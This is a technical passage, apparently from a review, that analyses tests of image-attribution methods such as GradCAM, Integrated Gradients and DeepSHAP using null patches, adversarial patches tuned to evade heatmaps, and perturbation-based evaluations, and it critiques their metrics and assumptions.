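| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 | 0.469 | −0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
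| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.931 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

The paper sets no pass mark, but it names Extremal Perturbation, GradCAM and IBA as the best methods in the null test and the two-patch test. They beat the other six methods by a large margin in both. Of the three, only GradCAM also does well in the one-patch test.

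### What the null score measures

Khakzar and colleagues describe the null score as the credit given to the null patch relative to all the credit in the heatmap. The formula they print has a different numerator:

Σ_A S_a / Σ S_a

Here the numerator adds up the credit for A, the patch that drives the output, so a good method would score high, but in the table low scores are better. The preprint, the published paper and the copy in the dissertation all print this formula.

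Replacing A with N in the numerator makes the formula match the description, but the results still don't fit. FullGrad's score of 1.00 would mean that on average it gave all of its credit to the null patch and none to A or the noise. Khakzar and colleagues instead suggest that FullGrad may treat every feature as important, which would give the null patch at most half of the credit. DeepSHAP's score of 1.03 would mean that the null patch received more than the total credit, which is possible only if negative scores elsewhere reduce that total. They also describe the metric as considering only the patches and using the background just for scaling.

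The numbers make more sense as a ratio between the two patches:

Σ_N S_a / Σ_A S_a

A score of 1 then means N, the null patch, gets as much credit as A, the patch that drives the output. On this reading, Extremal Perturbation gives N about 5% as much credit as A, GradCAM 13.5% and Integrated Gradients more than half, while FullGrad and DeepSHAP do not distinguish between the patches. The paper never states such a ratio, so this reading is an inference from the results. Lower scores are better under either version, but the size of a method's error depends on which one is right.

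Negative attributions add to the uncertainty. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP can give a pixel a score below zero, and the printed formulas contain no absolute values. If the calculation kept the signs, large positive and negative scores within a patch could cancel out, and the patch would appear to get little credit.

All the patch scores also rely on adding up pixel scores. Khakzar points out that the Shapley value of a group of pixels is generally not the sum of the pixels' own Shapley values. For example, suppose an output is 1 when three pixels are all present and 0 otherwise. Each pixel has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the values of the first two add up to 2/3. If those two count as a single patch, the only players are the patch and the remaining pixel, and the patch gets 1/2.

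### Why some methods credit the null patch

Khakzar and colleagues suspect that backpropagation causes the problems with DeepSHAP, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, which all rely on it. In FullGrad, they suspect the gradients from the early layers. Earlier theoretical work had predicted problems with two of these methods. Weili Nie and colleagues argued in 2018 that Guided Backpropagation largely reconstructs the image, and Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi showed in 2020 that methods that approximate the Shapley value, as DeepSHAP does, can violate its axioms.

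Integrated Gradients is a harder case, because its own axioms give zero credit to any input on which the function does not depend. A null patch meets a different condition. Its presence or absence makes no difference, but a faded version of it might. Suppose x is the strength of patch A and y the strength of patch N, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the output is

x + 3xy(1 − y)

The second term disappears when y is 0 or 1, so N is null. Integrated Gradients fades both patches in together, so it passes through points where y is between 0 and 1. It gives A a credit of 1.5 and N a credit of −0.5, which add up to 1, the correct change in the output. The method has followed its definition exactly. In such a case, it fails the null test because the test and the method remove features differently, and the program may have no fault.

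Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP also need their own reference input. The patch is null relative to the noise background, but the paper doesn't specify whether these two methods used the same noise as their reference. If they used a black image instead, they would be explaining a different change in the output.

GradCAM may have succeeded partly because of the network's design. Khakzar explains that GradCAM extends an older method, CAM, which works on networks with a single linear layer between the last set of maps and the class scores. In such a network, the weight that connects a map to a class gives the map's contribution directly. With more layers in between, GradCAM has to approximate them with a linear function, and the approximation gets worse as layers are added. A standard ResNet has only the one linear layer. Khakzar and colleagues used a ResNet for their layer-by-layer tests,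 and the scores for its last layer match those in the main table, so GradCAM was probably tested under conditions that suit it.

The same maps limit GradCAM's precision. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last maps of a standard ResNet have only 7 × 7 cells, each corresponding to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Khakzar and colleagues think that the credit GradCAM still gives to the null patch may come from this low resolution.

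### Extremal Perturbation with one patch or two

Extremal Perturbation has the best score in the table for class sensitivity with two patches, 0.039, but a poor 0.759 with one. Integrated Gradients also scores 0.759 with one patch, and the paper lists it among the methods that can be insensitive to class. The paper's discussion says that only GradCAM succeeds with a single patch. The conclusion omits this qualification and lists Extremal Perturbation, GradCAM and IBA as the only methods that are class-sensitive and do not credit null patches.

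Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removing features may always select the only predictive feature in an image, even when it predicts another class. This is plausible for Extremal Perturbation, which explains output b by looking for a region that preserves b. If the patch has almost no effect on b, nearly every region preserves b equally well, so the search has little basis for choosing one. In the one-patch test, removing the patch still changed the output by 6.49% on average, which may have been the strongest signal available in an image of noise.

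The problem could also affect photographs. If someone asks why a network gave "baboon" a low score for a picture of a coffee cup, the method might produce a heatmap of the cup, although the cup has no bearing on that score. The same method could work well on a picture that contains both a cup and a baboon.

### Which methods split the credit?

Guided Backpropagation has the highest saturation score, 0.703, but it also credits null patches and highlights both patches whichever class it is explaining. Khakzar and colleagues warn against taking its score as evidence that it divides credit fairly, because a method that highlights everything will also highlight both sufficient patches.

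Extremal Perturbation scored −0.680, which fits its purpose of finding the smallest sufficient region. In the preprint, Khakzar and colleagues note that it could also have kept part of each patch, but the score and their example images suggest that it usually selects one. They write that IBA, which scored −0.223, sometimes favours one patch because it also keeps a region that preserves the prediction.

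GradCAM++ has the second-lowest score, −0.571, which the paper doesn't comment on. The paper's explanation for the other two methods, that they search for a minimal region, doesn't apply to GradCAM++. The score also fits poorly with the statement that the remaining methods mostly credit both patches. But because the score is a correlation, we can't tell from it whether GradCAM++ ignored one of the patches or credited both fairly evenly, with some variation.

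### Results from different layers

IBA and GradCAM++ can use the higher-resolution maps from earlier layers of a network, which give more detailed heatmaps. Khakzar and colleagues tested this on a ResNet at four depths, from layer 1 near the input to layer 4 near the output. Lower scores are better.

| Method and test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, null patch | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
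| IBA, two patches | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| IBA, one patch | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |
| GradCAM++, null patch | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
| GradCAM++, two patches | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| GradCAM++, one patch | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |

Moving GradCAM++ from layer 4 to layer 3 nearly doubles its scores in the null test and the two-patch test. At layer 1, its heatmaps for the two outputs are almost the same. One would expect this if the method has to approximate more of the network as it moves away from the output.

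IBA's scores don't support the conclusion by Khakzar and colleagues that the two methods comply with the axioms only at the final layer. IBA's null score is slightly better at layer 3 than at layer 4, and its one-patch score is best at layer 3 and worst at layer 4. Even at layer 1, its null score of 0.315 is better than the best score for GradCAM++. The results do support the paper's milder advice to use deep layers.

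### Agreement with other evaluations

Khakzar's dissertation also contains an earlier study that compared six of these methods on ordinary images. In one experiment, the researchers restored the pixels of a blurred photograph in the order given by each heatmap. A method scores well if the network's output recovers quickly. On ImageNet, IBA scored 0.713, GradCAM 0.703, Extremal Perturbation 0.676, Guided Backpropagation 0.529, DeepSHAP 0.430 and Integrated Gradients 0.358.

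The team also ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. ROAR retrains the network after each round of deletion. With Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until about 70% of the pixels were gone. The three methods that did best in the null test again did better.

The agreement suggests that the null test measures something that also matters on ordinary images. The support is not fully independent, since the patch tests and the earlier study share two researchers. The agreement may also reflect an advantage that both tests give to smooth heatmaps. The team suspected that smoothness helped in ROAR, and when they smoothed another method's heatmaps, its results rose to the level of GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation. Smoothness might similarly help in a test that checks only which of two square regions gets the credit.

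Other evaluations gave different results from the patch tests. According to the appendix on earlier evaluations, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients do well in some deletion tests, while FullGrad and GradCAM++ can find important features. The explanation given there is that the latter two reveal the right region when only one part of the image strongly activates the network. Their weakness shows when a second strongly activating region belongs to another class, and the null patch is designed to create such a region.

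### Limitations that the researchers acknowledge

The tests can show that a method breaks an axiom, but Khakzar states that they cannot prove that a method satisfies one. A method with a good average over 1,000 inputs may still break the axiom on others. This limit applies to all the methods, including GradCAM.

Most of the other stated limitations concern the optimisation. In the preprint, Khakzar and colleagues mention the difficulty of balancing the loss terms and the time needed to generate the patches. They consider the time acceptable because the framework only needs to be set up once.

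Some axioms are also harder to turn into patches than others. Khakzar expects completeness, for example, to require more complicated objectives. A null patch has a known correct score of zero, but a test of completeness has to check that all the attributions add up to the change in the output.

The researchers think an attribution method should identify what contributed to the output for any input, including off-distribution ones, so they do not consider the strangeness of the images a limitation.

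## What do adversarial patches and perturbations show about explanations?

Khakzar and colleagues put their patches on noise, while Subramanya and colleagues pasted theirs onto ordinary photographs, so that an attack on the classifier also tests the explanation. In one example, a network correctly classifies a photograph of a French bulldog. An attacker then replaces a square in one corner, and the network predicts "soccer ball". Only the square has changed, so it must contain the cause of the new prediction, and a correct heatmap for "soccer ball" must highlight at least some of it.

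This argument doesn't determine how much of the heatmap the patch deserves, because the rest of the photograph may also have contributed.

### Patches that stay out of the heatmap

Subramanya and colleagues scale each GradCAM heatmap so that its values add up to 1, then add up the values inside the patch to get the energy ratio. The patch covers 8.2% of the image, so a uniform heatmap would have an energy ratio of 8.2%.

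GradCAM does well on ordinary patches, which are optimised only to produce the target class. On VGG19, a standard image network, it placed an average of 76.26% of its heatmap on the patch.

The team then optimised a second kind of patch, which also had to keep the heatmap away from itself:

minimise ℓ(x̃, t) + λ Σ_patch G_t(x̃)

Here x̃ is the photograph with the patch, ℓ is the cross-entropy for the target class t, and G_t is the scaled heatmap for that class. The second term is the energy ratio, weighted by λ. The optimiser can reduce this term by following gradients because GradCAM is computed from the network's activations and gradients.

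The table compares the two kinds of patch. GAIN is a version of VGG19 trained with outlines of the objects in each image to improve its GradCAM heatmaps.

| Network | Ordinary patch: reached target | Ordinary patch: energy ratio | Tuned patch: reached target | Tuned patch: energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.26% | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
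| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.34% | 37.90% | 94.70% | 3.2% |

The VGG19 results come from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Those for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 come from 5,000, with the patch in the opposite top corner. The GAIN results come from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes. GAIN's special training offered no protection, since the tuned patch reached its target as often as the ordinary one.

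The VGG19 average may include the 22% of photographs in which the tuned patch missed its target. A heatmap that ignored the patch in those cases might have been right. But even if the energy ratio was zero in all of them, the average for the successful attacks would be only 6.80% / 0.7788 = 8.7%, which is about what a uniform heatmap would give.

A person inspecting the heatmap might still notice an unusually blank corner, so Subramanya and colleagues made another set of patches that pushed the heatmap towards the opposite corner. These patches were no longer conspicuously blank or bright, with 14.99% of the heatmap falling on the patch and 7.57% on the opposite corner. They produced the target class in 83.5% of photographs.

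Subramanya and colleagues also tested whether patches tuned against GradCAM would be hidden from occlusion, and concluded that they were. On GAIN, the patch's share of the occlusion heatmap fell from 80.44% to 31.59%. That is still almost four times the share in a uniform heatmap, so on average occlusion still highlighted the patch, only less strongly.

### Failures without any tuning

GradCAM sometimes missed patches that were not optimised to evade it. The team optimised a universal patch for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and tested it on GAIN. For 15 classes, more than 60% of the heatmap fell on the patch. The share was 16.9% for the "horse" patch, 1.1% for "plant" and 0.0% for "bus", although the "plant" and "bus" patches produced the intended prediction in 98.7% and 92.6% of photographs.

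These results come from many photographs but apparently only one patch per class. Another "bus" patch, optimised from a different random start, might have shown up clearly. The failures therefore show that GradCAM can miss an effective patch by chance, but they don't prove that it has a general problem with buses.

### How GradCAM can miss a patch

One possible cause is that GradCAM averages the gradient over each map. VGG19 has several fully connected layers after its last maps, so the same activation can have different effects at different positions, and the average hides these differences. Suppose a map has two cells. The patch produces an activation of 2 in the first cell, where the gradient is 3, and the second cell has a gradient of −5. If the score is linear in these activations, the first cell adds 6 to it. But the average gradient is −1, so GradCAM computes −1 × 2 = −2 for the first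 cell and replaces the negative value with zero. A tuned patch could exploit such maps.

That explanation doesn't work for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Both networks average each feature map and then apply one linear layer, so every cell in a map has the same gradient. In these networks, a patch could instead raise activations elsewhere in the map. Each cell in a late layer responds to a large part of the image, but GradCAM assigns the credit to the cell's own position. The heatmap may therefore correctly locate the activations that produced the score but not the pixels that caused those activations.

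A third possibility is that GradCAM is only partly at fault, because a patch optimised with cross-entropy can succeed without raising the one score that GradCAM explains. Suppose "soccer ball" has a score of 5 and "French bulldog" a score of 9. A patch that lowers "French bulldog" to 4 changes the prediction but leaves the "soccer ball" score at 5. A correct heatmap for the "soccer ball" score would not highlight the patch, even though the patch caused the misclassification.

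This matters even more for untargeted patches. Such a patch may make the runner-up class the prediction just by suppressing the original class, and the evidence for the runner-up could be anywhere in the photograph. On VGG19, an ordinary untargeted patch contained 50.87% of the heatmap, compared with 76.26% for a targeted patch. Tuning reduced the untargeted patch's share to 2.61%.

The published results include predictions and energy ratios but not how much each patch raised the target's score, so we can't tell how many of the apparent failures are errors in explaining the score. The tester could resolve this by measuring the target score with and without each patch and keeping only the patches that raise it substantially. An apparent failure is stronger evidence of such an error in tests like those of Khakzar and colleagues, which constrain the outputs directly.

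### Typical behaviour and the worst case

GradCAM assigned little importance to null patches in the tests by Khakzar and colleagues, and it usually highlighted the ordinary patches here. Its failure on tuned patches doesn't contradict those results, because an optimisation that includes the heatmap searches for the patches on which GradCAM fails. Patches optimised without GradCAM are a sample of the many that would drive the target output, so their average score estimates how GradCAM behaves on patches of that kind.

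For example, suppose a million patches would produce the label "soccer ball", and GradCAM misses 100 of them. A random sample of 1,000 patches would contain 0.1 of the missed patches on average, so a typical test would find no failures. An optimiser that follows the heatmap's gradient could still reach one of the 100. GradCAM would then have an error rate of 0.01% and still be easy to fool.

The average result is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know why a network misclassified a photograph and has no reason to suspect interference. It suggests that GradCAM will usually reveal a strong local cause similar to the tested patches. But a region that GradCAM leaves unmarked may still have influenced the network, as the patches for "bus" and "plant" did.

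The worst case matters when someone benefits from a misleading explanation. Subramanya and colleagues give the example of someone who manipulates medical records to charge an insurance company. An inspector who relies on GradCAM could approve an altered scan because the heatmap seems reasonable. The tuned patches show that this is possible, but not how often GradCAM is wrong about unaltered photographs.

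Other methods also tend to find ordinary patches. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) masked the pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest. This changed predictions more readily for attacked images than for normal photographs, especially when the attack was a patch. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) also describes dense clusters of attribution around patches, with the caveat that the intended object may be highlighted too.

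Worst-case results are harder to compare between methods. Occlusion did better than GradCAM on the tuned patches, but those patches were tuned against GradCAM. A fair comparison would also need patches tuned against occlusion with similar effort.

Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, tried a worst-case attack on a defence that locates patches with SmoothGrad. When they tuned universal patches to avoid being highlighted in the heatmap, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 4.9% on average. They explain that a patch must strongly influence the output to change the prediction, and that tuning it to avoid the heatmap reduces that influence.

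This may mean that SmoothGrad is harder to fool than GradCAM, but the attack also took a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used only 200 training images and reduced the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad's average from 50 to 5, yet a single patch still took about 18 days on one dataset. A longer or better search might have found patches that fool the defence, so the low success rate is weaker evidence than a successful attack would be. The need for each patch to work on every photograph probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because the universal patches that Subramanya and colleagues tuned against GradCAM reached their targets in at least 84% of photographs for 19 of the 20 classes.

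### Perturbing the whole image

Most adversarial attacks change the whole image slightly instead of replacing one region. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, used three such attacks on VGG16 and compared the heatmaps for each image before and after the attack. Each heatmap explained the class the network predicted for that version of the image. For every existing method they tried, the two heatmaps looked the same, although the prediction had changed.

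Gu and Tresp argue that a different decision should produce a different heatmap, so they count the similarity against the methods. One could instead count it in the methods' favour, since they still find the object. The similarity could also be justified if the attack works by altering the pixels of a dog's head, because the head may then be responsible for both the correct prediction and the wrong one.

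Gu and Tresp also found that Guided Backpropagation highlights nearly the same pixels for different classes but gives them different values. Heatmaps are usually rescaled separately before they are drawn, which hides this difference. In each colour channel, they therefore divide each heatmap by its total, subtract the scaled heatmap for a competing class and set negative values to zero. For example, if two pixels have scores of 6 and 2 for one class and 3 and 3 for another, the scaled heatmaps are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.25, -0.25), which becomes (0.25, 0).

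The subtraction explains why one class scores higher than another, which fits an attack that changes the order of the class scores. Gu and Tresp altered the pixels each method ranked highest in attacked images and checked how often the network returned to the correct class. It recovered more often with their method than with the alternatives. They point out that altering too many pixels also destroys the real object, and that they assume the attacker doesn't know about their method.

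### Undoing the attack pixel by pixel

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, turned the same idea into a check for heatmaps. Their attribution method, also called CAMERAS, is a relative of GradCAM that combines activations and gradients from several enlarged copies of an image to produce finer detail. The supplement to *CAMERAS* (2021) describes the check:

1. Attack the whole image so that the network predicts a wrong class.
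2. Compute a heatmap and rank the pixels by importance.
3. Restore the original pixels in that order and record the probability of the original class.
4. Compare the area under the resulting curve with that of an ideal heatmap, which would restore the full probability almost immediately.

The score is (ideal area − actual area) / ideal area, so lower is better. If the original probability is 0.9 and the average during the restoration is 0.6, the score is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9 = 0.33.

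Jalwana and colleagues reason that an attack seeks the pixels where small changes have the greatest effect, and that a heatmap should find the same pixels. This treats importance as sensitivity to small changes, which is only one meaning of the term. A feature can be responsible for an output even if changing it slightly has no effect, as in the one-input network for which the plain gradient is zero.

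The comparison has a more direct problem. The attack in the first step penalises changes outside the region that CAMERAS itself considers important:

minimise J(x + p, t) + β‖p(1 − Ψ)‖

Here J is the cross-entropy for the class t that the network considers least likely, p is the perturbation, Ψ is the CAMERAS heatmap and β is 50. Using the heatmap reduced the size of the perturbation by 56.5% on average while the network remained 99.99% confident in the wrong class, so the heatmap contains useful information about the network. But the attack also concentrates the perturbation on the pixels CAMERAS ranks highest, so restoring pixels in that order should undo the attack quickly. CAMERAS beat GradCAM in this check on a small number of example images, but a fairer comparison would use an attack that doesn't depend on either method.

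### Perturbation instead of deletion

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) use a simpler attack to avoid the strange images that deletion tests produce. Their program raises or lowers every pixel value by 1, on the standard scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. It then undoes the changes in the order given by the heatmap. A good heatmap should restore the original class probability quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. If the attack fails to change the prediction, the tester can skip the image.

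The team applied this test to 14 attribution methods and two deliberately useless heatmaps, one from an edge detector and one filled with random values. They used five networks on each of three datasets: ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays. The table shows average scores for some of the methods and results from a standard deletion test.

| Heatmap | Perturbation test (higher is better) | Deletion test (lower is better) |
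|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.295 |
| Gradient | 0.544 | 0.293 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.496 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.488 | 0.295 |
| GradCAM | 0.477 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.332 |
| Random values | 0.281 | 0.302 |

In the deletion test, a random heatmap scored better than GradCAM and GradCAM++. The perturbation test ranked the random heatmap last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations of dataset and network. It also ranked the methods slightly more consistently across the combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.466, compared with 0.236 for deletion and 0.432 for a test that inserts pixels into a blurred image.

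Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method currently available. But the test has a built-in preference for gradients. For a small perturbation, the increase in the loss is approximately

ε Σ |gᵢ|

where ε is the size of the change and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for pixel i. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 5, −2 and 1, and ε is 1. The attack raises the loss by about 8, and restoring the first pixel removes 5 of that. The best order is therefore the one that ranks pixels by the size of their gradients. If a heatmap uses the gradient of the class probability, this is exactly its ranking, because the gradient of the cross-entropy is the same gradient multiplied by a constant for the whole image. SmoothGrad ranks pixels by an average of nearby gradients, so it has a similar advantage.

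Consistent rankings don't remove this concern, because a test that favours gradients should favour them on every network. The class probability rose or stayed level in 96.7% of restoration steps, whereas about 65% of steps in the older tests went in the expected direction. According to the formula, undoing any pixel's change reduces the loss, so the probability should rise steadily whether or not the images resemble the training data. This explanation is simpler than that of Nieradzik and colleagues, who take the result as evidence that the images stay close to the training distribution. Larger perturbations made the curves less steady, as one would expect when the approximation becomes less accurate.

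The plain gradient also did poorly on Khakzar and colleagues' null patches, where GradCAM was among the best. The null test measures whether a method can identify which of two regions produced the output, whereas the perturbation test measures how well it finds pixels where a tiny change matters.

### Why a patch gives a clearer answer

A patch leaves about 92% of the photograph unchanged, so a heatmap that concentrates on those pixels has missed the change. A perturbation of the whole image changes almost every pixel, so knowing that the cause lies among the changed pixels rules out almost none of the image. Treating the entire image as the patch would give every heatmap an energy ratio of 100%.

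To say which heatmap is correct, the tester would need to know how much each small change contributed, which is the attribution problem the test was supposed to solve. The sizes of the changes don't help, because they are nearly all equal in the test by Nieradzik and colleagues, and in other attacks they also depend on the step rule and the penalties.

The tester also can't treat a changed heatmap as an error. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues made perturbations that greatly changed a network's heatmap but not its prediction. Subramanya and colleagues object that the perturbation may have created stronger evidence for the same class in another part of the image, in which case the heatmap should change. Their own whole-image attack, designed to fool both the classifier and GradCAM, raised GradCAM's error in locating the original object from 66.68% to 76.02%, but they acknowledge that such results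 don't necessarily show that the explanation is wrong.

The same difficulty arises outside attacks. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies heatmaps for networks that recognise AI-generated pictures. It describes the evidence in such pictures as a texture statistic spread across the image, with no compact object for a heatmap to highlight.

Whole-image perturbations are more useful than patches for measuring the effect of a group of pixels. If restoring the heatmap's top 5% of pixels does much more to bring back the original prediction than restoring a random 5%, the heatmap has identified pixels that mattered to the attack. This is a form of deletion test that uses small pixel changes, and it can compare heatmaps' pixel rankings on ordinary photographs. But a low score could mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that it correctly shows what contributed to the output, while the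 test measures only sensitivity to small changes.

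## Is the patch really the right answer?

A patch confines the cause of an output to a small region, but testing an explanation also requires knowing what that region did. Khakzar and colleagues write that their framework guarantees that a null patch doesn't "contribute" to the output, meaning that the output doesn't change when the patch replaces the reference input, which in their tests is random noise. The guarantee holds only for this meaning of "contribute", and only as far as the optimisation succeeded.

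### The patch and its pixels

The patch as a whole raises the output, but some of its pixels may have no effect and others may lower it.

Suppose a patch has four pixels whose true contributions are 8, 2, 0 and 0. One heatmap gives them these scores, and another gives them 0, 0, 5 and 5. Both heatmaps put a total of 10 on the patch, so a test that adds up the scores rates them equally, although the second is wrong about every pixel.

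In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show that a network may not use everything in an image that looks like evidence. They trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When the team showed it the objects separately, it classified both edge objects correctly, but its accuracy on the central objects was 50%, which is chance. A correct heatmap for this network would leave out the central objects.

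Part of a generated patch could have no effect on the network's response. A tester could check for this by running the network on pieces of the patch. Without that check, the tester can't tell whether a heatmap that highlights only one corner of the patch is wrong or correctly leaves out the inactive part.

### How null is a null patch?

The optimisation usually leaves a small effect, which averaged 7.12% of the output in the null test.

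With only two patches, the tester can measure the remaining effect instead of assuming that it is zero. Four runs of the network are enough to calculate the exact Shapley value of each patch. Suppose output a has these values:

| Patches present | Output a |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A, which drives the output | 10 |
| N, the null patch | 1.4 |
| A and N | 10.6 |

N adds 0.4 to the plain noise and 0.6 when A is already there, so its average contribution is 0.5. A adds 9 to the plain noise and 9.2 when N is already there, so its average contribution is 9.1. A correct explanation would therefore give N about 5% as much credit as A.

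This matters for the best scores in the null test, which were 0.047 for Extremal Perturbation and 0.135 for GradCAM. The score is probably the ratio of the credit for N to the credit for A. Extremal Perturbation would then be more accurate if the true ratio was 0.05, and GradCAM if it was 0.13. Remaining effects of this size are much too small to explain the plain gradient's score of 0.835.

The figure of 7.12% is also relative to the whole output, not to A's contribution. If the output is already 6 on plain noise and A raises it to 10, a change of 7.12% is about 0.7, or 18% of what A contributed. The size of the change relative to A's contribution therefore depends on how high the output was without a patch.

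The penalties also leave out cases in which only part of A is present. Suppose A supplies 14 units of evidence and N supplies 2. The network subtracts 3 from the total, turns negative results into zero and limits the output to 10. N alone produces 0, the same as plain noise, and A produces 10 with or without N, so N passes as null. But when half of A is covered, N raises the output from 4 to 6.

A method that estimates Shapley values for single pixels averages over many combinations of this kind, so it should give N some credit. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the null-player axiom for one pixel covers 2^50,175 combinations of the others. The optimisation checks N as a single block in two of them.

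### Effects that cancel out

Suppose a patch consists of two pixels, one that adds 3 to the output and one that subtracts 3. Removing the whole patch doesn't change the output, so the patch is null. Neither pixel is null, because removing either one alone changes the output by 3. A correct pixel-level heatmap gives them scores of +3 and −3.

If the tester adds up these scores with their signs, the total is 0 and the method passes. If the tester takes absolute values first, the total is 6 and the method fails, even though its scores were correct. Khakzar and colleagues print a formula that uses plain sums, but other evaluations, such as *Feature salience*, take absolute values.

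Plain sums have the opposite weakness. A method could give scores of +50 and −50 to two pixels that do nothing, and their total would still be 0.

The optimisation could easily produce a patch whose effects on a cancel out. N also has to raise another output, b, and the patterns that do this may raise a as well. The loss penalises only the total change in a, so the optimiser can reduce the penalty by adding a pattern elsewhere in N that lowers a by the same amount. How often this happens is unknown, but measuring a with each half of N separately would reveal some cases.

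Cancellation would affect some methods more than others. Zhang and colleagues point out that GradCAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation produce smooth heatmaps and report only positive contributions. GradCAM also works on a coarse grid, where the effects of neighbouring pixels may cancel before they reach the heatmap. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP give every pixel its own score, which can be negative. If the calculation used absolute values, this difference could explain part of the three smooth methods' lead in the null test.

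Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on networks whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew the true contributions. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often confused positive and negative contributions, even among neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The scores in a patch may then cancel, leaving a plain sum near zero. If the scores in A add up to 0.2 and those in N to 0.6, N gets three times as much credit as A, however large the individual scores in A are. DeepSHAP's null score of 1.03 may therefore depend more on the signs it assigns than on where it finds importance.

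### What the background contributes

The tests give the patch all the credit for the change from plain noise, because nothing else in the image changed. But the patch may need the noise around it. Suppose the output is 9 when the patch and a certain noise pattern are both present, and 0 otherwise. Relative to plain noise, the patch contributed 9. Relative to a black image, which contains neither, each has a Shapley value of 4.5. Each answer is correct for its reference input, but in these tests a method that uses a black image would appear wrong to give the background half the credit.

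Khakzar and colleagues say that their framework doesn't depend on the reference, since they ensure a patch is null relative to it and their metric considers only the patches. But a patch that is null relative to one reference may not be null relative to another. For example, output a might be 10 with both patches in place and 10 when noise replaces N, but 7 when a blank square replaces N. Occlusion with the blank square would then give N a credit of 3, which is correct relative to that square, but the correct credit relative to noise is 0.

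Moving the patch around during optimisation makes it less likely to rely on particular noise pixels, but it may still rely on having similar noise around it.

A patch can also raise an output by suppressing evidence against it. Suppose the noise contains patterns that lower the "espresso" score from 5 to 1, and the patch stops the network from responding to them. The score returns to 5, so the patch contributed 4, but nothing in it needs to resemble espresso. Highlighting the patch in a heatmap is correct because the patch changed the score, but it doesn't mean that the network detected espresso there.

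Suppressor variables in statistics pose a similar problem, because they improve a prediction although they are unrelated to what it predicts. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with a signal s and a disturbance d. The inputs are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, so a model can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂.

On its own, x₂ contains no information about s. But setting it to zero changes the output from 5 to 7, so x₂ contributes by the definition Khakzar and colleagues use. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces the effect to x₁ mixing the two sources, so that once x₁ is known to be 7, learning that x₂ is 2 fixes s at 5.

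*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises popular attribution methods for giving credit to suppressors. This objection is fair if a scientist uses a heatmap to find features related to a disease, because a suppressor such as x₂ is not related to it. The objection is weaker if someone wants to know what the network used. A field of noise with generated patches has no true label that a feature could be related to, so the patch tests can only be about the network's output.

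### Sensitivity at the end of an optimisation

The plain gradient is especially likely to miss a contribution when the input is an optimised stimulus. At a maximum, no small change can raise the output, so the gradient is zero for every pixel that hasn't reached the limit of its range.

Suppose the score is 10 − (x − 3)². The optimisation moves x from 0 to 3, which raises the score from 1 to 10, so x contributes 9, but the gradient at x = 3 is zero. If an optimisation succeeded completely, the plain gradient could therefore be zero across the patch even though the patch raised the score. In practice this happens only partly, because the optimisation may stop early, some pixels reach their limits, and the generator that produces the patch restricts the possible changes.

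The reverse can happen with a null patch. In the earlier example, where the output is x + 3xy(1 − y) and x and y are the strengths of A and N, the gradient at full strength is 1 for A and −3 for N. Weakening N slightly would raise the output, so the plain gradient correctly gives N a larger absolute value than A, but it would still fail the null test.

The plain gradient's poor null score therefore counts against using it to find out what contributed to an output, but doesn't show that it measures sensitivity incorrectly.

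One solution is to define the correct answer separately for each use of an explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) does this for two tasks. In the first, a feature counts if raising it gives a higher average output than lowering it. In the second, a feature counts if changing it affects the output more than changing 80% of the other features does. Near full strength, N fails the first criterion because raising it lowers the output, but it could meet the second. Its contribution is zero by the definition in the patch tests.

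Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) observe in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that researchers have not agreed on a definition of attribution. No single ground truth can therefore be fair to every method, and a test result is useful only when the definition it relies on is stated.

### Published criticism of the framework

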